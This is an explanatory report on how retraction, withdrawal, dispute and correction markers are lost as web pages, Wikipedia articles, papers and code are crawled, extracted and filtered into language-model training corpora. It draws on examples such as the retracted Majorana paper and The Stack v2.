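# How editorial status gets lost when web text is scraped into training corpora

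## What editorial status is and where it is recorded

Editorial status is what the people responsible for a text say about its standing: that it is a draft, unreviewed, disputed, corrected, withdrawn or retracted. They record it in a status marker, such as a banner on the page, a word in front of the title or an entry in a database. Developers train language models on text copied from the web, and copying a page's text does not necessarily copy its marker. A retracted paper can therefore appear in the training data with no sign that it was retracted.

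A paper's editorial status can change after publication, as it did for a 2018 physics paper that was retracted in 2021. *Quantized Majorana conductance* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2018), published in *Nature*, reported that the electrical conductance of a nanowire device levelled off at 2e²/h, where e is the charge of the electron and h is the Planck constant. Theory predicts that value for Majorana zero-modes, quasiparticles that physicists hope to use in quantum computers. Two former members of the research group, Sergey Frolov and Vincent Mourik, then found that the raw data did not match the published figures. The team recalibrated the experiment, and the plateau moved by 8 per cent, to above the predicted value. In *Retraction Note* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2021), the team wrote that they could "no longer claim the observation of a quantized Majorana conductance".

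*Nature* now lists the paper as "RETRACTED ARTICLE: Quantized Majorana conductance" and has "RETRACTED ARTICLE" stamped across the pages of the PDF. Delft University of Technology, where much of the work took place, also keeps a copy in its repository. In June 2026, five years after the retraction, the repository's record didn't mark the paper's status in any way. It had a link to the full text and the original abstract, with the claim that the plateau "strongly supports the existence of Majorana zero-modes". The cover sheet on the repository's manuscript gives citation details and copyright terms but doesn't mention the retraction. Delft's separate research portal does list the retraction note in its entry for the paper. In April 2026, the title of the University of Maryland's entry still described the paper as under an expression of concern, the warning that came before the retraction.

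Databases often fail to show that an article has been retracted. In April 2021 Prescrire, a French bulletin on medicines, summarised a check of 500 retracted articles. Depending on the database, between 25 and 70 per cent of them carried no sign of the retraction. The worst was Sci-Hub, which distributes papers without the publishers' permission. A later study, *An analysis of availability and implications of unlabeled retracted articles on Sci-Hub*, reported that about 85 per cent of the retracted articles there were unlabelled.

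### What each status means

A *draft* is a text that its writer has not yet declared finished. The label warns of gaps and coming changes, but the existing sentences may be correct. *Unreviewed* means there is no record that anyone other than the writer has checked the text. Preprints, which researchers post online before a journal's referees have read them, get this status from the server that hosts them. The value of a review depends on the reviewer. Volunteers on the German Wikipedia mark revisions as reviewed after looking mainly for vandalism. Journal referees examine method and argument, but *Nature*'s referees still passed the Majorana paper.

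Anyone who edits Wikipedia can mark an article as *disputed* by adding a maintenance template, a reusable tag that usually appears as a box above the text. The nearest equivalent in journals is the expression of concern, which is issued by the journal's editors. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose guidance many journals follow, recommends one when doubts about a paper are credible enough to warn readers but there is not yet enough evidence to decide whether to correct or retract it, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. The editors may later clear, correct or retract the paper, but if they never resolve the matter, the expression of concern can stay permanently.

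A *corrected* text is one in which the publisher or issuing authority has acknowledged and fixed an error without withdrawing the rest. When the European Union finds a mistake in a law, it prints a corrigendum with the replacement wording in its Official Journal and leaves the original publication unchanged. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) cites the French version of Directive 2002/15/EC, which required certain records to be kept for at least one year, where the corrected version requires two. Unlike most disputes and retractions, a correction supplies the right answer, which in law means the wording that applies.

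*Withdrawn* mostly applies to preprints. On arXiv, a large preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, authors withdraw their own papers and must give a reason. According to arXiv's *Withdrawing an article*, publication in a journal is not an acceptable reason. bioRxiv's *Preprint withdrawals* (2023) sets out similar rules for biology, except that the server may also withdraw a paper itself when an author's institution reports fraud or unethical behaviour. Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) collected more than 14,000 withdrawn arXiv papers and sorted the authors' explanations into ten categories, from critical errors to breaches of policy.

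A journal that *retracts* a paper tells readers that they can no longer rely on its findings, but people often take a retraction to mean more than that. The COPE definition in NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), a guideline from an American standards body for publishing and libraries, covers honest error as well as misconduct. COPE's newer guidelines add papers whose authorship nobody can verify. Gracia matched 12,651 papers in one scientific training corpus to retraction records and counted the reasons in the notices, which often give several. Errors or unreliable results came up for 27 per cent of the papers, plagiarism, where the result may well be true, for 11 per cent, and falsified or fabricated data for only 7 per cent. In the Majorana case, outside experts "found no evidence of fabrication", according to QuTech's *Timeline retracted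 Majorana papers*, a chronology from the Delft institute concerned. The university found negligence but no violation of scientific integrity.

Retracted papers normally stay online because journals and preprint servers want to keep the scientific record complete. NISO reserves removal of the text for rare cases, such as a court order or a danger to health. Web scrapers will therefore keep finding retracted papers, and without the retraction marker they have little basis for distinguishing these papers from sound ones.

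### Where the marker is stored

A marker is safest as a sentence in the text, because anyone who copies the whole text copies the marker too. In 2020, QuTech published a news item titled *Expression of concern about quantized Majorana conductance publication*. It later added a line at the foot saying that the authors had retracted the article.

Banners and message boxes appear next to the text. arXiv puts a banner on the earlier versions of a withdrawn paper, but the same page still links to the full text. In a PDF, a watermark can show the status. The watermark on the Majorana paper is obvious to a human reader, but when software converts the PDF to plain text, it comes out at the end of each page in three pieces: "RETRACTED A", "RTIC" and "LE".

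A status label is more likely to survive in the title than elsewhere, since indexes and search engines copy titles. bioRxiv has put "Withdrawn:" in front of the titles of withdrawn papers since August 2023. NISO recommends "RETRACTED:" and insists on the colon, which distinguishes the label from ordinary uses of the word, as in a dental paper on "Retracted Teeth".

Some markers are meant for machines. NISO asks publishers to put retraction data in a page's metatags, which are lines of code that browsers do not display. Wikipedia uses a metatag in its drafts to ask search engines not to list them. A web server can also send such an instruction in its header, a few technical lines that precede the page. The page's address may also contain a marker. Wikipedia keeps drafts in their own namespace, or division of the site, and their titles and addresses begin with "Draft:". The Maryland entry has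 the words "expression concern" in its address. arXiv adds a version number to each identifier, as it explains in *Submission Version Availability*, and counts a withdrawal as a new version. An identifier ending in "v1" therefore doesn't show whether the authors withdrew the paper in version 2.

Other markers are kept in separate documents or databases. The Majorana retraction note and EU corrigenda are separate publications with their own identifiers. The publisher MDPI writes in *Amending the Scientific Record* that it issues each retraction notice under the names of the paper's authors, so that a search finds both. Internet standards, known as RFCs, keep their original wording, and their publisher lists the errors separately. For example, RFC 3390, on how much data a connection may send at the start, still has "larger" in a passage where a verified erratum corrects it to "smaller". Outside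 databases such as Retraction Watch's list retractions of journal articles.

Editorial markers are hardest to find when they exist only in the revision history. An author on bioRxiv may replace a withdrawn preprint with a corrected version. The paper's permanent link then leads to the new text, and the withdrawal statement remains only in the history.

| Where the marker is | Example | If someone copies only the main text | If someone saves the whole page or file |
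|---|---|---|---|
| In a sentence | Added line in a news item | Copied | Copied |
| In a banner, template or watermark | arXiv's withdrawal banner | Usually lost; a watermark may come through in pieces | Copied |
| In the title | "RETRACTED:" | Copied only along with the title | Copied |
| In hidden code or a server header | Search-engine instruction on Wikipedia drafts | Lost | Code copied; header only if stored as well |
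| In the address or namespace | "Draft:" | Lost unless the title repeats it | Kept only if the copier records the address |
| In a separate notice | EU corrigendum | Lost | At most a link to it |
| In an outside database | RFC errata list | Lost | Lost unless the page links to it |
| In the revision history only | Withdrawal of a since-repaired preprint | Lost | Lost unless the copier saves the history too |

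### How a page becomes training data

A language model first learns from a pretraining corpus, a collection of text that can contain trillions of words. Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its crawler, a program that fetches pages and follows their links, stores each page as it appears on the day it is fetched. A copy of the Majorana paper crawled in 2019 has no editorial marker because the journal had not yet added one.

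Corpus builders then extract plain text from the stored page. The software tries to keep the main text and drop the boilerplate (menus, footers and boxes), but a warning box can look a lot like boilerplate. Next, filters remove pages that are in the wrong language, too short or apparently of poor quality. Deduplication finds identical or nearly identical documents and keeps only some of them. If one copy of a paper has a notice and another doesn't, either may be kept.

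For training, software cuts the remaining text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the average of

−log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability the model gave it. Only tokens enter this formula. A retraction that exists in a server header or a database has no effect on the result unless someone writes it into the text. The news can still reach the model by another route, for example through a press report on the retraction elsewhere in the corpus.

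Many chatbots can also search the web while they answer. The system fetches a document and places its text in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. A marker that a publisher adds today can therefore affect tomorrow's answer, whereas knowledge from training stops at the date of the last data. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) describes a test of Consensus, a search tool for research. In June 2025, reporters asked it questions based on 21 retracted papers, and it cited 18 of them without noting the retractions. After the company added retraction data to its search engine, the tool cited five in August. Lookup still has delays, because most academic search engines do not check for retractions at the moment of the search.

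Gracia's experiments compared the two kinds of knowledge. Five models first answered 59 questions about officially corrected passages without any documents to consult. Of the 127 answers that committed to one version, 57 gave the erroneous one. Gracia then showed the models both passages and asked which one applied. Without labels, they picked the corrected passage 53 per cent of the time, little better than chance. When the prompt included each passage's date and the word "corrigendum", the four larger models picked it 99 to 100 per cent of the time. This test was easy because the label nearly reveals the answer, and it does not show what effect the same label would have in training text.

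### Three kinds of failure

When a model repeats a retracted finding as fact, the crawler may never have copied the retraction marker. A crawler that fetches the Delft manuscript, for example, gets text with no status marker, so better extraction software would not help. In other cases, the crawler stored the marker but a later step removed it, as when an extractor discards a warning box. The marker may also have stayed in the training text but had no effect, so that the model learned the finding as firmly as it would have without the word "retracted".

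These failures need different kinds of evidence. Comparing a corpus with the original pages can reveal missing markers, and the stored crawl can show at which step they were lost. Researchers have to test the model itself to establish what it has learned, preferably against a second model that differs only in its training text, because a model can get a passage wrong for many reasons.

Gracia tried a comparison of this sort with an older type of legal language model, which fills in missing words. Its training data included a collection of EU laws in which Gracia had found the errors but none of the corrigenda. Gracia predicted that the model would favour the erroneous wording at least five percentage points more often than the general model it was built from. Across 1,602 pairs of passages, the legal model favoured the error in 53.0 per cent and the general model in 54.6 per cent, so Gracia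 could not show that the missing corrigenda had changed the model.

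## How mirrors, forks and snapshots drop the marker

Crawlers can pick up copies that never had the original's status marker. Such copies of Wikipedia are easy to find because its licence lets anyone republish its text, including parts that no experienced editor has checked.

### Wikipedia's instructions to search engines

Wikipedia uses the "noindex" metatag to ask search engines not to list drafts or new articles that nobody has checked. Wikipedia's page on controlling search engine indexing sets out the rules as they stood in June 2025. All drafts have the tag, and nobody can switch it off for a single draft. A new article keeps it until a reviewer "patrols" the article (checks it and marks it as acceptable) or until 90 days have passed, after which editors cannot put it back. The software automatically patrols articles by trusted authors. Some templates that propose an article for quick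 deletion also hide it from search engines, but not once it is more than 90 days old.

In 2012, Wikipedia's editors decided that unpatrolled articles should stay out of search engines until someone had reviewed them. The developers who implemented this added a time limit because they assumed reviewers would reach every article within 90 days. By 2022 the reviewers could not keep up. About 14,000 articles were waiting, and one reviewer estimated that only around 100 of some 750 editors with the right to review did much reviewing. The reviewers asked for the limit to be removed, and the argument that followed is recorded in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Extend PageTriageMaxAge (noindex) for unpatrolled articles at enwiki*, a page on the site where Wikimedia's developers track changes to their software.

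The software stores an article's review status in a database table, separate from the article's text. It hides an article only if the table lists it as unreviewed, and most old articles aren't in the table. One developer's worry that the change would hide millions of old articles was therefore unfounded. A clean-up job also deletes the entries of reviewed articles after 30 days, so a missing entry can mean either that a reviewer approved the article or that the article is older than the review system.

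Other objections hurt the request more. The time limit also protected against vandals, who could add a noindex instruction to a template and remove many articles from search results at once. A volunteer wrote a patch to prevent this. Another developer warned that search engines rarely revisit a page after finding it marked noindex, so an article could stay out of the results for months after its approval. The same developer expected mirrors to benefit, because a mirror funded by advertising has a reason to strip out the tag, and a search engine may then treat the mirror as the original publisher. Meanwhile, the reviewers had cleared the backlog, and only 142 articles were waiting when someone checked that autumn. A supporter of the request eventually marked it as declined, blaming "small objections that added up into enough objections to stall this".

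Even a permanent noindex tag would do little to keep unchecked text out of training data. The tag is a request to leave a page out of search results, which a search engine may ignore, and it does not forbid anyone to copy the page. A mirror that republishes a draft puts its own page code around the text, so the tag is lost unless the mirror's operator adds it again. The operator may also leave "Draft:" out of the title. A corpus builder could skip every page with a noindex tag, but that would work only for pages crawled from Wikipedia itself or from a mirror that had kept the tag.

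Wikipedia makes a stronger request in its robots.txt file, which lists pages that crawlers should not visit at all. These include the debates in which editors decide whether to delete an article. A crawler that follows the file can therefore collect a doubtful article without the discussion of what is wrong with it.

Losing the "unreviewed" status may matter less than these numbers suggest. In 2022, a developer looked through the older unpatrolled articles and found that other editors had already cleaned up nearly all of them or tagged them for problems. But those tags are maintenance templates, which can also be lost in copying.

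### Grokipedia as a partial fork

Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched on 27 October 2025, consists partly of articles copied from Wikipedia and partly of articles rewritten by xAI's language model, Grok. For *What did Elon change?* (2025), Triedman and Mantzarlis collected 883,858 articles, nearly all that the site had at launch. Of these, 56 per cent had a notice at the foot that the content came from Wikipedia. To compare the two encyclopedias, they split the articles of both into chunks of 250 tokens and used a small model to turn each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity between the chunks, which has a maximum of 1, averaged 0.90 for articles with the notice and 0.77 for articles without it.

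Some of the articles without a notice also copied parts of Wikipedia word for word. The one on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India repeated Wikipedia's error "Commissioned on 1996".

Grok mostly left the weaker articles alone. In a random sample of 30,000, articles with low quality ratings were much more likely to have the Wikipedia notice than those in the two highest classes. Grok had rewritten most of the 2,056 articles that Wikipedia's editors list as controversial, and 93 per cent of them had no notice.

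Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, found a similar pattern using logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of an outcome when the others stay the same. Popularity was the strongest predictor of whether Grokipedia had an article at all. The estimated probability rose from 0.5 per cent for the least-viewed Wikipedia pages to 83 per cent for the most-viewed. Among the articles Grokipedia did have, Grok was more likely to have rewritten those with many references or many recent reverts, in which one editor undoes another's change. The researchers counted an article as rewritten if it lacked the Wikipedia notice, which is only a rough guide. Triedman and Mantzarlis found exact copies without the notice, and articles with it have a public log of Grok's edits.

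Frequent reverts are a sign of a dispute, so articles that Wikipedia's editors were fighting over tend to appear on Grokipedia as a single machine-written account. Hadad and colleagues note that this no longer shows the disagreement openly. Articles that were poor but undisputed tend to keep Wikipedia's own words. Both groups of researchers compared text, references and editing activity but did not count maintenance templates, so it is unknown how many warnings were lost.

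Copies of Wikipedia probably drop the marker often, because some lack even the footnotes. PolitiFact found Grokipedia articles that reproduced Wikipedia's text but left out its citations and reference lists. *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025) compared 17,790 pairs of articles and found that Grokipedia's were longer and had fewer references per word. Wikipedia's "citation needed" tag is a small mark after a sentence, like a footnote, so a copying process that drops footnotes could easily drop the tag too.

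A fork also stops receiving corrections from its source. Grokipedia has its own procedure, in which readers suggest changes and Grok reviews them, but DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, reported that the reviews had stopped around 24 April 2026. As far as they could tell, they wrote in a passage quoted by the Indian news site ThePrint, "no entry has changed in more than three months". By then Grokipedia had six million articles, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk’s AI answer to Wikipedia has quietly stopped updating*. At the end of September, Grok was again checking some articles and processing suggestions, according to CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026). If an editor had added a dispute tag to a Wikipedia article in June 2026, a crawler visiting Grokipedia in July would have found the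 text as it stood in April or earlier.

### The date of a snapshot

Most corpus builders who want Wikipedia itself also work from old copies. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) points out that training sets take Wikipedia's text from its regular downloadable snapshots, not from the live site. If a snapshot is taken between a bad edit and its reversal, the bad edit stays in every dataset built on that snapshot.

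How many such errors a snapshot contains depends on how long they last. Suppose that errors enter an encyclopedia at a steady rate of λ a day and that each survives for an average of D days before an editor removes it. At any moment, and therefore in any snapshot, there are about

λ × D

errors. If vandals make 1,000 bad edits a day and each survives for two hours, a snapshot contains about 80 of them. If only ten subtle errors a day get in but they survive for 60 days, it contains 600. Fast correction of vandalism thus protects a snapshot well, while plausible mistakes that take weeks to attract a revert or a dispute tag are over-represented in it.

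The number of unreviewed articles in a snapshot can vary greatly with its date. A snapshot made when the reviewers filed their request in 2022 would have contained about 14,000 articles still waiting for review, and one made later that year would have contained perhaps a few hundred. The article text in either snapshot would not have shown which articles were unreviewed, because the review status is in a separate table.

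Snapshots can also preserve a warning for too long. If editors settle a dispute and remove the tag the day after the snapshot, the copy still presents the article as disputed. A corpus builder can correct both problems only by recording the text's source revision and comparing it with the article's later history.

Journal papers usually go much longer than Wikipedia articles between being published and receiving a marker. For the Majorana paper, the gap was three years. A newer snapshot of the journal's site would include the retraction, but it would not correct copies on other sites.

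### Copies of papers outside the journal

A journal can mark a retracted paper on its own site but has no control over the versions that authors have posted elsewhere. In the Majorana case, someone at Delft would have to notice the retraction and edit the repository's record. On a personal website, the author would have to do this, and may have changed employer or not want to advertise the retraction. Publishers also have no control over Sci-Hub, where most of the retracted articles had no label.

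Publishers also supply copies directly to AI developers. In 2024 Informa, the parent company of the journal publisher Taylor & Francis, announced a $10 million agreement that gave Microsoft access to nearly 3,000 journals for training AI. Informa expected more than $75 million in AI revenue that year. Wiley and other publishers have made comparable deals. These archives include retracted papers unless someone removes them, and the companies have not publicly described any step to remove or label them.

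Their silence doesn't prove that the markers were missing. A publisher that follows NISO's advice has already labelled the title and the page's code, and it could deliver both labels with the text. No one outside the companies can check, because the files are private. The publisher is in a better position than any other supplier of copied papers to mark the retracted ones, since it issued the retractions. But it has a financial incentive not to filter them out, because filtering costs money and leaves less text to sell. Labelling would keep the papers in, but the labels would need updating. Journals retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, and a paper retracted after delivery stays unmarked in the developer's copy unless the publisher sends a correction and the developer applies it.

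arXiv goes further than most journals and removes part of what it holds. Authors generally upload their papers as LaTeX, a plain-text format with typesetting commands, and the source files are convenient for corpus builders because they don't require anyone to extract text from a PDF. Porto (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, tried to download the source of 25 papers that authors had withdrawn because the result was already known. Porto had picked them at random from the withdrawn papers that Rao and colleagues collected. For all 25, arXiv's server answered that the file did not exist.

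None of the 25 sampled papers still had its source available, but the true share of withdrawn papers with available source could be as high as 11 per cent (at the 95 per cent confidence level). The share might also differ for papers withdrawn for other reasons. It is unclear when the source files were removed. Earlier in the same project, Porto downloaded the source of 26 papers that had already been withdrawn, and later found that those files were gone too.

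Because of the removal, anyone who builds a corpus from arXiv's source files today gets no withdrawn papers, which is safer than getting them unmarked. Older bulk downloads still contain the full text of papers that were withdrawn later, with no marker. These copies are now the only ones usable by software that reads only LaTeX, and a builder who wants to label them has to match them to arXiv's withdrawal records. Software that reads PDFs can also use the earlier versions that arXiv still links to from the pages of withdrawn papers.

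### Old versions of code

Programmers often copy files from one project to another. When the original project fixes a bug, each copy keeps the bug unless its owner applies the same fix. The nearest thing to a status marker is the record of the fix in the original project's history, and someone who copies only the file doesn't get that record.

*Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025) measured how often this had happened in The Stack v2, a public dataset for training models that write code. The study examined nearly 600 million samples, each one version of a file. Its method depends on Git, which most open-source projects use to record their history. For every version of a file, Git computes a hash, a short code that depends only on the file's contents, so identical files have the same hash even if they have different names or are in different projects.

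Jahanshahi and Mockus looked up the hashes from The Stack v2 in World of Code, a research collection that covers almost all public projects and has about 45 times as many file versions. For each commit, a saved change in a project's history, World of Code stores pairs (bₒ, bₘ), where bₒ is the old version of a file and bₘ is the modified one. If a sample's hash appeared as bₒ in any pair, someone in some project had replaced that version with a newer one. The researchers could so find a repair even when the project The Stack v2 took the file from had never applied it.

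They then judged the purpose of each change by the message its programmer wrote with the commit. They counted a commit as a bug fix if the message contained a word such as "fix", "bug", "error" or "patch", and as the repair of a known vulnerability if it contained a CVE number, the identifier of a publicly catalogued security flaw. They applied the method to the full dataset and to "smol", a smaller version that the dataset's makers had deduplicated and filtered.

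| | Full dataset | "smol" version |
|---|---|---|
| File versions | 582,933,549 | 87,175,702 |
| Share with a newer version | 17.3% | 10.2% |
| Share of those that a bug fix had replaced | 17.3% | 14.4% |
| Share of the bug-fixed versions whose fix named a known vulnerability | 2.4% | 1.9% |

Each percentage is a share of the row above it. Multiplying them gives about 3 per cent of the full dataset as code with a recorded bug fix, and about 0.07 per cent as code with a recorded security fix. These figures are rough because the researchers estimated the first percentage from a random 1/128 of the file versions but the other two from a random 1/128 of the commits, where a file that many projects have copied and changed is more likely to appear. For known vulnerabilities in the smol version, they made a complete count and found 19,944 affected file versions, about one in 4,400. The fixes mentioned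 6,947 different vulnerabilities.

Only 26 per cent of the smol files were also in the list for the full dataset, so the two columns do not show the same files before and after cleaning. The lower percentages for smol may therefore not be due to deduplication.

Searching commit messages for keywords produces both false positives and false negatives. Of the 20 commits that Jahanshahi and Mockus checked by hand, three were not clearly bug fixes. The search misses repairs that programmers described in other words, and security fixes whose messages give no CVE number. A newer version can introduce new bugs. About 58 per cent of the samples had never been changed since they were first saved, so they have no repair to find. The researchers suspect that hardly anyone uses this code and that nobody has therefore looked for its bugs, but they did not test this. They also did not train a model on the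 repaired files to see whether it would write safer code.

The Stack v2 collected files from many projects without checking whether another project had replaced them. An old snapshot doesn't explain most of these cases. Half of the commits that updated the files date from June 2020 or earlier, so the repaired versions had been public for years when the dataset came out in 2024.

Checking only the project that the dataset names as a file's source would often fail too. About 15 per cent of the samples in the full dataset appeared in more than one project. For two thirds of these, The Stack v2 named a different source project from the one where World of Code had the earliest record of the file. A corpus builder who looked in the named project for later fixes would then be searching the history of a copy.

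## What text extraction, filtering and rewriting remove

A crawler may save the original page with its status marker intact, but most conversions to plain text deliberately leave out part of the page. Which part depends on whether the corpus builders start from a wiki source file, a web page or a PDF. Filters can then remove more, and for some newer corpora a language model edits or rewrites what remains.

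### Wikipedia's source files

Wikipedia's editors write articles in a markup language called wikitext. To mark an article as disputed, an editor adds a command such as {{Disputed}} at the top. The text of the warning is stored on a separate template page, and Wikipedia's software inserts it when it displays the article. A program that reads only the article's wikitext therefore gets the command but not the text of the warning.

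Most corpus builders use their own scripts to flatten Wikipedia's downloadable source files into text, according to *Wikipedia Structured Contents Dataset on Hugging Face*. Wikimedia Enterprise, which sells access to Wikipedia's data, wrote this to promote a dataset that keeps more. It lists tables, infoboxes, references and the date of the last revision among the losses, but does not mention dispute tags. Scripts that delete templates remove those tags too. Deleting a template is much easier than expanding it into the text readers see, because one template can call others and the script would need copies of all of them.

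NVIDIA's toolkit for preparing training data, NeMo Curator, also starts from the source files and strips the wikitext to plain text. According to NVIDIA's *Wikipedia*, each output record contains the article's text, title, identifier, address and language, and the name of its source file. No field records the templates or the revision number. The file name includes a date, however, so someone with a copy of the same download could still look up which warnings an article had.

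### FineWiki

Deleting templates can also damage ordinary sentences, because editors use them for tasks such as converting miles to kilometres. *FineWiki* (Penedo, 2025) is a dataset of 61.6 million Wikipedia pages in 325 languages, as they stood in August 2025. According to Penedo, it starts from HTML, the code that browsers display, because text produced by templates is difficult to reconstruct. In the HTML version of an article, Wikipedia's software has already replaced each template with its words, so a dispute warning is visible text that an extractor could keep.

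FineWiki's extractor removes the message boxes that carry editorial notices. The dataset's card, the page that describes it, counts these boxes as boilerplate, along with tables of contents, navigation boxes and categories. The extractor does save the contents of infoboxes, the panels that summarise an article's main facts, in a separate field. The pipeline can evidently recognise a box and store its contents, but it does this only for boxes about the article's subject.

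FineWiki also leaves out most sections with titles such as "References", "Notes" and "External links". According to the card, this drops the citations "without harming the main body". But it makes a well-sourced article harder to distinguish from one without sources, and missing sources are what many maintenance templates flag. If an editor has noted in the reference list that a cited paper was retracted, that note is lost too. The card does not describe how short tags inside sentences, such as "citation needed", are handled. FineWiki keeps the wikitext (where available) and the revision number in separate fields, so a corpus builder could recover the missing templates.

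An older dataset, KaraKaraWitch's *SuperWIKI Cleaned* (2023), removed the warnings more openly. It took all "Notices" out of the English Wikipedia but recorded the removed templates in a field called "issues", and its card advises users to consider "adding flags back" if they want to tell readers about possible problems. Training a model on the text field alone still leaves out the warnings.

### Main text and boilerplate on web pages

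Outside Wikipedia, warning boxes have no standard name or layout, so an extractor has to estimate which parts of a page matter. *An Empirical Comparison of Web Content Extraction Algorithms* (Bevendorff, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) includes "banners" among the parts to leave out. The term probably refers to advertising banners, but a program that classifies a box by its position, length or links may also remove a retraction banner.

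Three free programs, jusText, trafilatura and resiliparse, extracted the text of several large open corpora. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026) examines why each team chose its program. The Pile's team chose jusText after inspecting its output by eye, and Nemotron-CC's team chose it because it yielded 28.6 per cent more high-quality tokens. FineWeb used trafilatura, while DCLM used resiliparse, which was eight times faster than trafilatura and gave the same benchmark results. None of these teams recorded the choice as a decision about headings or other structure, let alone status markers.

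jusText cuts a page into blocks, roughly its paragraphs, and classifies them in two stages, which the documentation of *justext 0.1.0*, a version in the programming language Rust, sets out. It first looks at each block alone and measures its length, the share of its characters that belong to links and the share of its words that are stopwords. Stopwords are very common words such as "the" and "of", which are frequent in full sentences and rare in menus. Long blocks of prose pass, and blocks full of links fail. jusText then decides the unclear cases by their neighbours, so a short line has a better chance next to good paragraphs than next to menus. Masaryk University in Brno, which uses the program to clean its own text collections, includes "short notes" among the things it removes.

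Trafilatura relies more on the page's code. Its documentation describes the main content as usually the central part of the page, including any titles but not the side bars, header or footer. The program deletes sections that match its lists of unwanted patterns, then goes through the page twice to delete boxes, lists and paragraphs made up largely of links. According to its source code, it keeps text only from listed types of page element, such as headings, paragraphs and quotations. Generic boxes, called "divs", are on the list only in some settings, so a warning coded as a paragraph may survive where the same warning in a div would be lost. Trafilatura can also fall back on jusText or another extractor. The clean-up list in its code for these fallbacks includes "aside", an element that a site might well use for an editor's note.

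Resiliparse can extract either all visible text or only what it classifies as main content. Resiliparse's *HTML2Text* shows both on a small test page. Extracting only the main content removes the menu and the copyright line but keeps the heading. Both outputs omit the page's title, which a browser shows on the tab, because resiliparse reads only the body of the page. If a publisher puts "RETRACTED:" only in the page's title or metatags, resiliparse leaves it out.

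A retraction stamp may also be a picture. By default, resiliparse includes a picture's alt text in its output. Alt text is the short description that web designers add for people who cannot see the picture. In NeMo Curator's version, alt text is off and main-content extraction is on, according to NVIDIA's reference page, *stages.text.download.html_extractors.resiliparse*.

Some extractors delete warnings because of their labels. For example, *decruft 0.1.3* has a rule that deletes nearly every element labelled "alert", a common label for warning boxes. Decruft is a small program that isn't known to have produced any training corpus.

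### A page with four markers

Suppose a medical wiki has a page about a drug trial that carries these four markers:

- a heading that consists of the word "RETRACTED"
- a banner directly below it: "This article has been retracted. Readers should not rely on its findings. See the retraction notice."
- an inline tag after one of the claims: "The drug halved the risk of stroke.[disputed]"
- a server header that asks search engines not to list the page

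The server header goes first, because extractors work only on the page itself.

What jusText does with the banner depends on the link. NVIDIA's *stages.text.download.html_extractors.justext*, the reference page for another part of NeMo Curator, gives a default limit of 0.2 for link density, the linked characters divided by all characters. The banner has exactly 100 characters. If the site links only the words "retraction notice", the density is

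17 / 100 = 0.17,

and the banner passes. If it links the whole phrase "See the retraction notice", the density is 0.25, and jusText discards the banner as boilerplate. Half of the banner's 16 words are stopwords, well above the limit of 0.32. It is still too short for jusText to accept it outright, so the neighbours decide. The article's text comes next, which should save it.

The heading "RETRACTED" is even shorter and has no stopwords. jusText keeps a heading if good text follows within 200 characters, as it does here. The resiliparse version in NeMo Curator has no such rule for headings and requires a stopword density of 0.32, while this heading's density is zero. NeMo Curator can therefore keep or drop the heading, depending on which of the two extractors is used.

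The inline tag is part of a paragraph, and an extractor that keeps the paragraph will normally keep the tag.

Google researchers built the C4 corpus from plain text that Common Crawl had already extracted, including menus. As Freeburg recounts, they then kept only the lines that "ended in a terminal punctuation mark", such as a full stop. This filter would delete the page's heading, "RETRACTED", because it ends in a letter. The banner could stay because it ends in a full stop, but the filter would delete it too if the designer had left out that full stop or put a "Close" button on the same line.

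Under C4's rule, the position of the inline tag can determine whether a paragraph is kept. If the tagged sentence is in the middle, the paragraph still ends in a full stop, so the filter keeps it, including the claim and the tag. If the tagged sentence comes last, the paragraph ends in a square bracket, so the filter deletes all of it, including sentences that nobody disputed.

The Pile's makers called C4's rule "too aggressive" in 2020. Freeburg writes that it removed more of C4's structural markup than any other single cause, and found heading symbols, the number signs that mark headings in Markdown, in only 0.02 per cent of C4's documents. In FineWeb, the share was 0.12 per cent in the first count and 0.19 per cent in a second. FineWeb can still contain headings without these symbols, because trafilatura's plain-text mode keeps a heading's words but omits the symbol. Llama 3's developers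 also deleted all Markdown symbols, after finding that they harmed a model trained mainly on web text.

The missing symbols probably matter little for a status marker. In Freeburg's tests on five language models, changing the notation of a heading had no measurable effect on how well the models predicted the text after it, but deleting the heading line made that text harder to predict. The tests did not cover whether the word "RETRACTED" in such a line affects a model's predictions.

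Freeburg wants corpora to include copies of long texts with every heading deleted, so that models learn to recognize where a new part begins without them. The deleted lines would be kept in a separate file so that anyone could restore them. Freeburg's program identifies a heading as a line of at most 100 characters that stands between blank lines and does not end like a sentence, so it would also treat a standalone line reading "RETRACTED" as a heading.

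### PDFs

A PDF mainly records where to draw each letter on the page. It has no labelled boxes, so a converter has to work out the reading order. If the publisher added a watermark as text, the converter extracts its letters along with all the others, which is how the stamp on the Majorana paper came out in three pieces. If the watermark is part of a scanned image, it survives only if the software recognises the large, pale letters as text. Corpus builders use both kinds of conversion. FinePDFs, for example, uses one program for PDFs that contain text and another for scans.

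Publishers may also print a notice in the header of each page. A converter that removes repeated headers would remove every copy of the notice, while one that keeps them could put the notice in the middle of a sentence that continues onto the next page.

Marks on scanned pages can end up in a model's output. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) mention an earlier model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, that produced the words "Digitized by Google". They wanted their own model to know nothing that happened after 1913, so they deleted library stamps, catalogue numbers, donors' notes, publishers' imprints and editors' credits from its training texts. A retraction notice is also a later addition, so anyone who wants a corpus of papers as they first appeared has a good reason to delete it.

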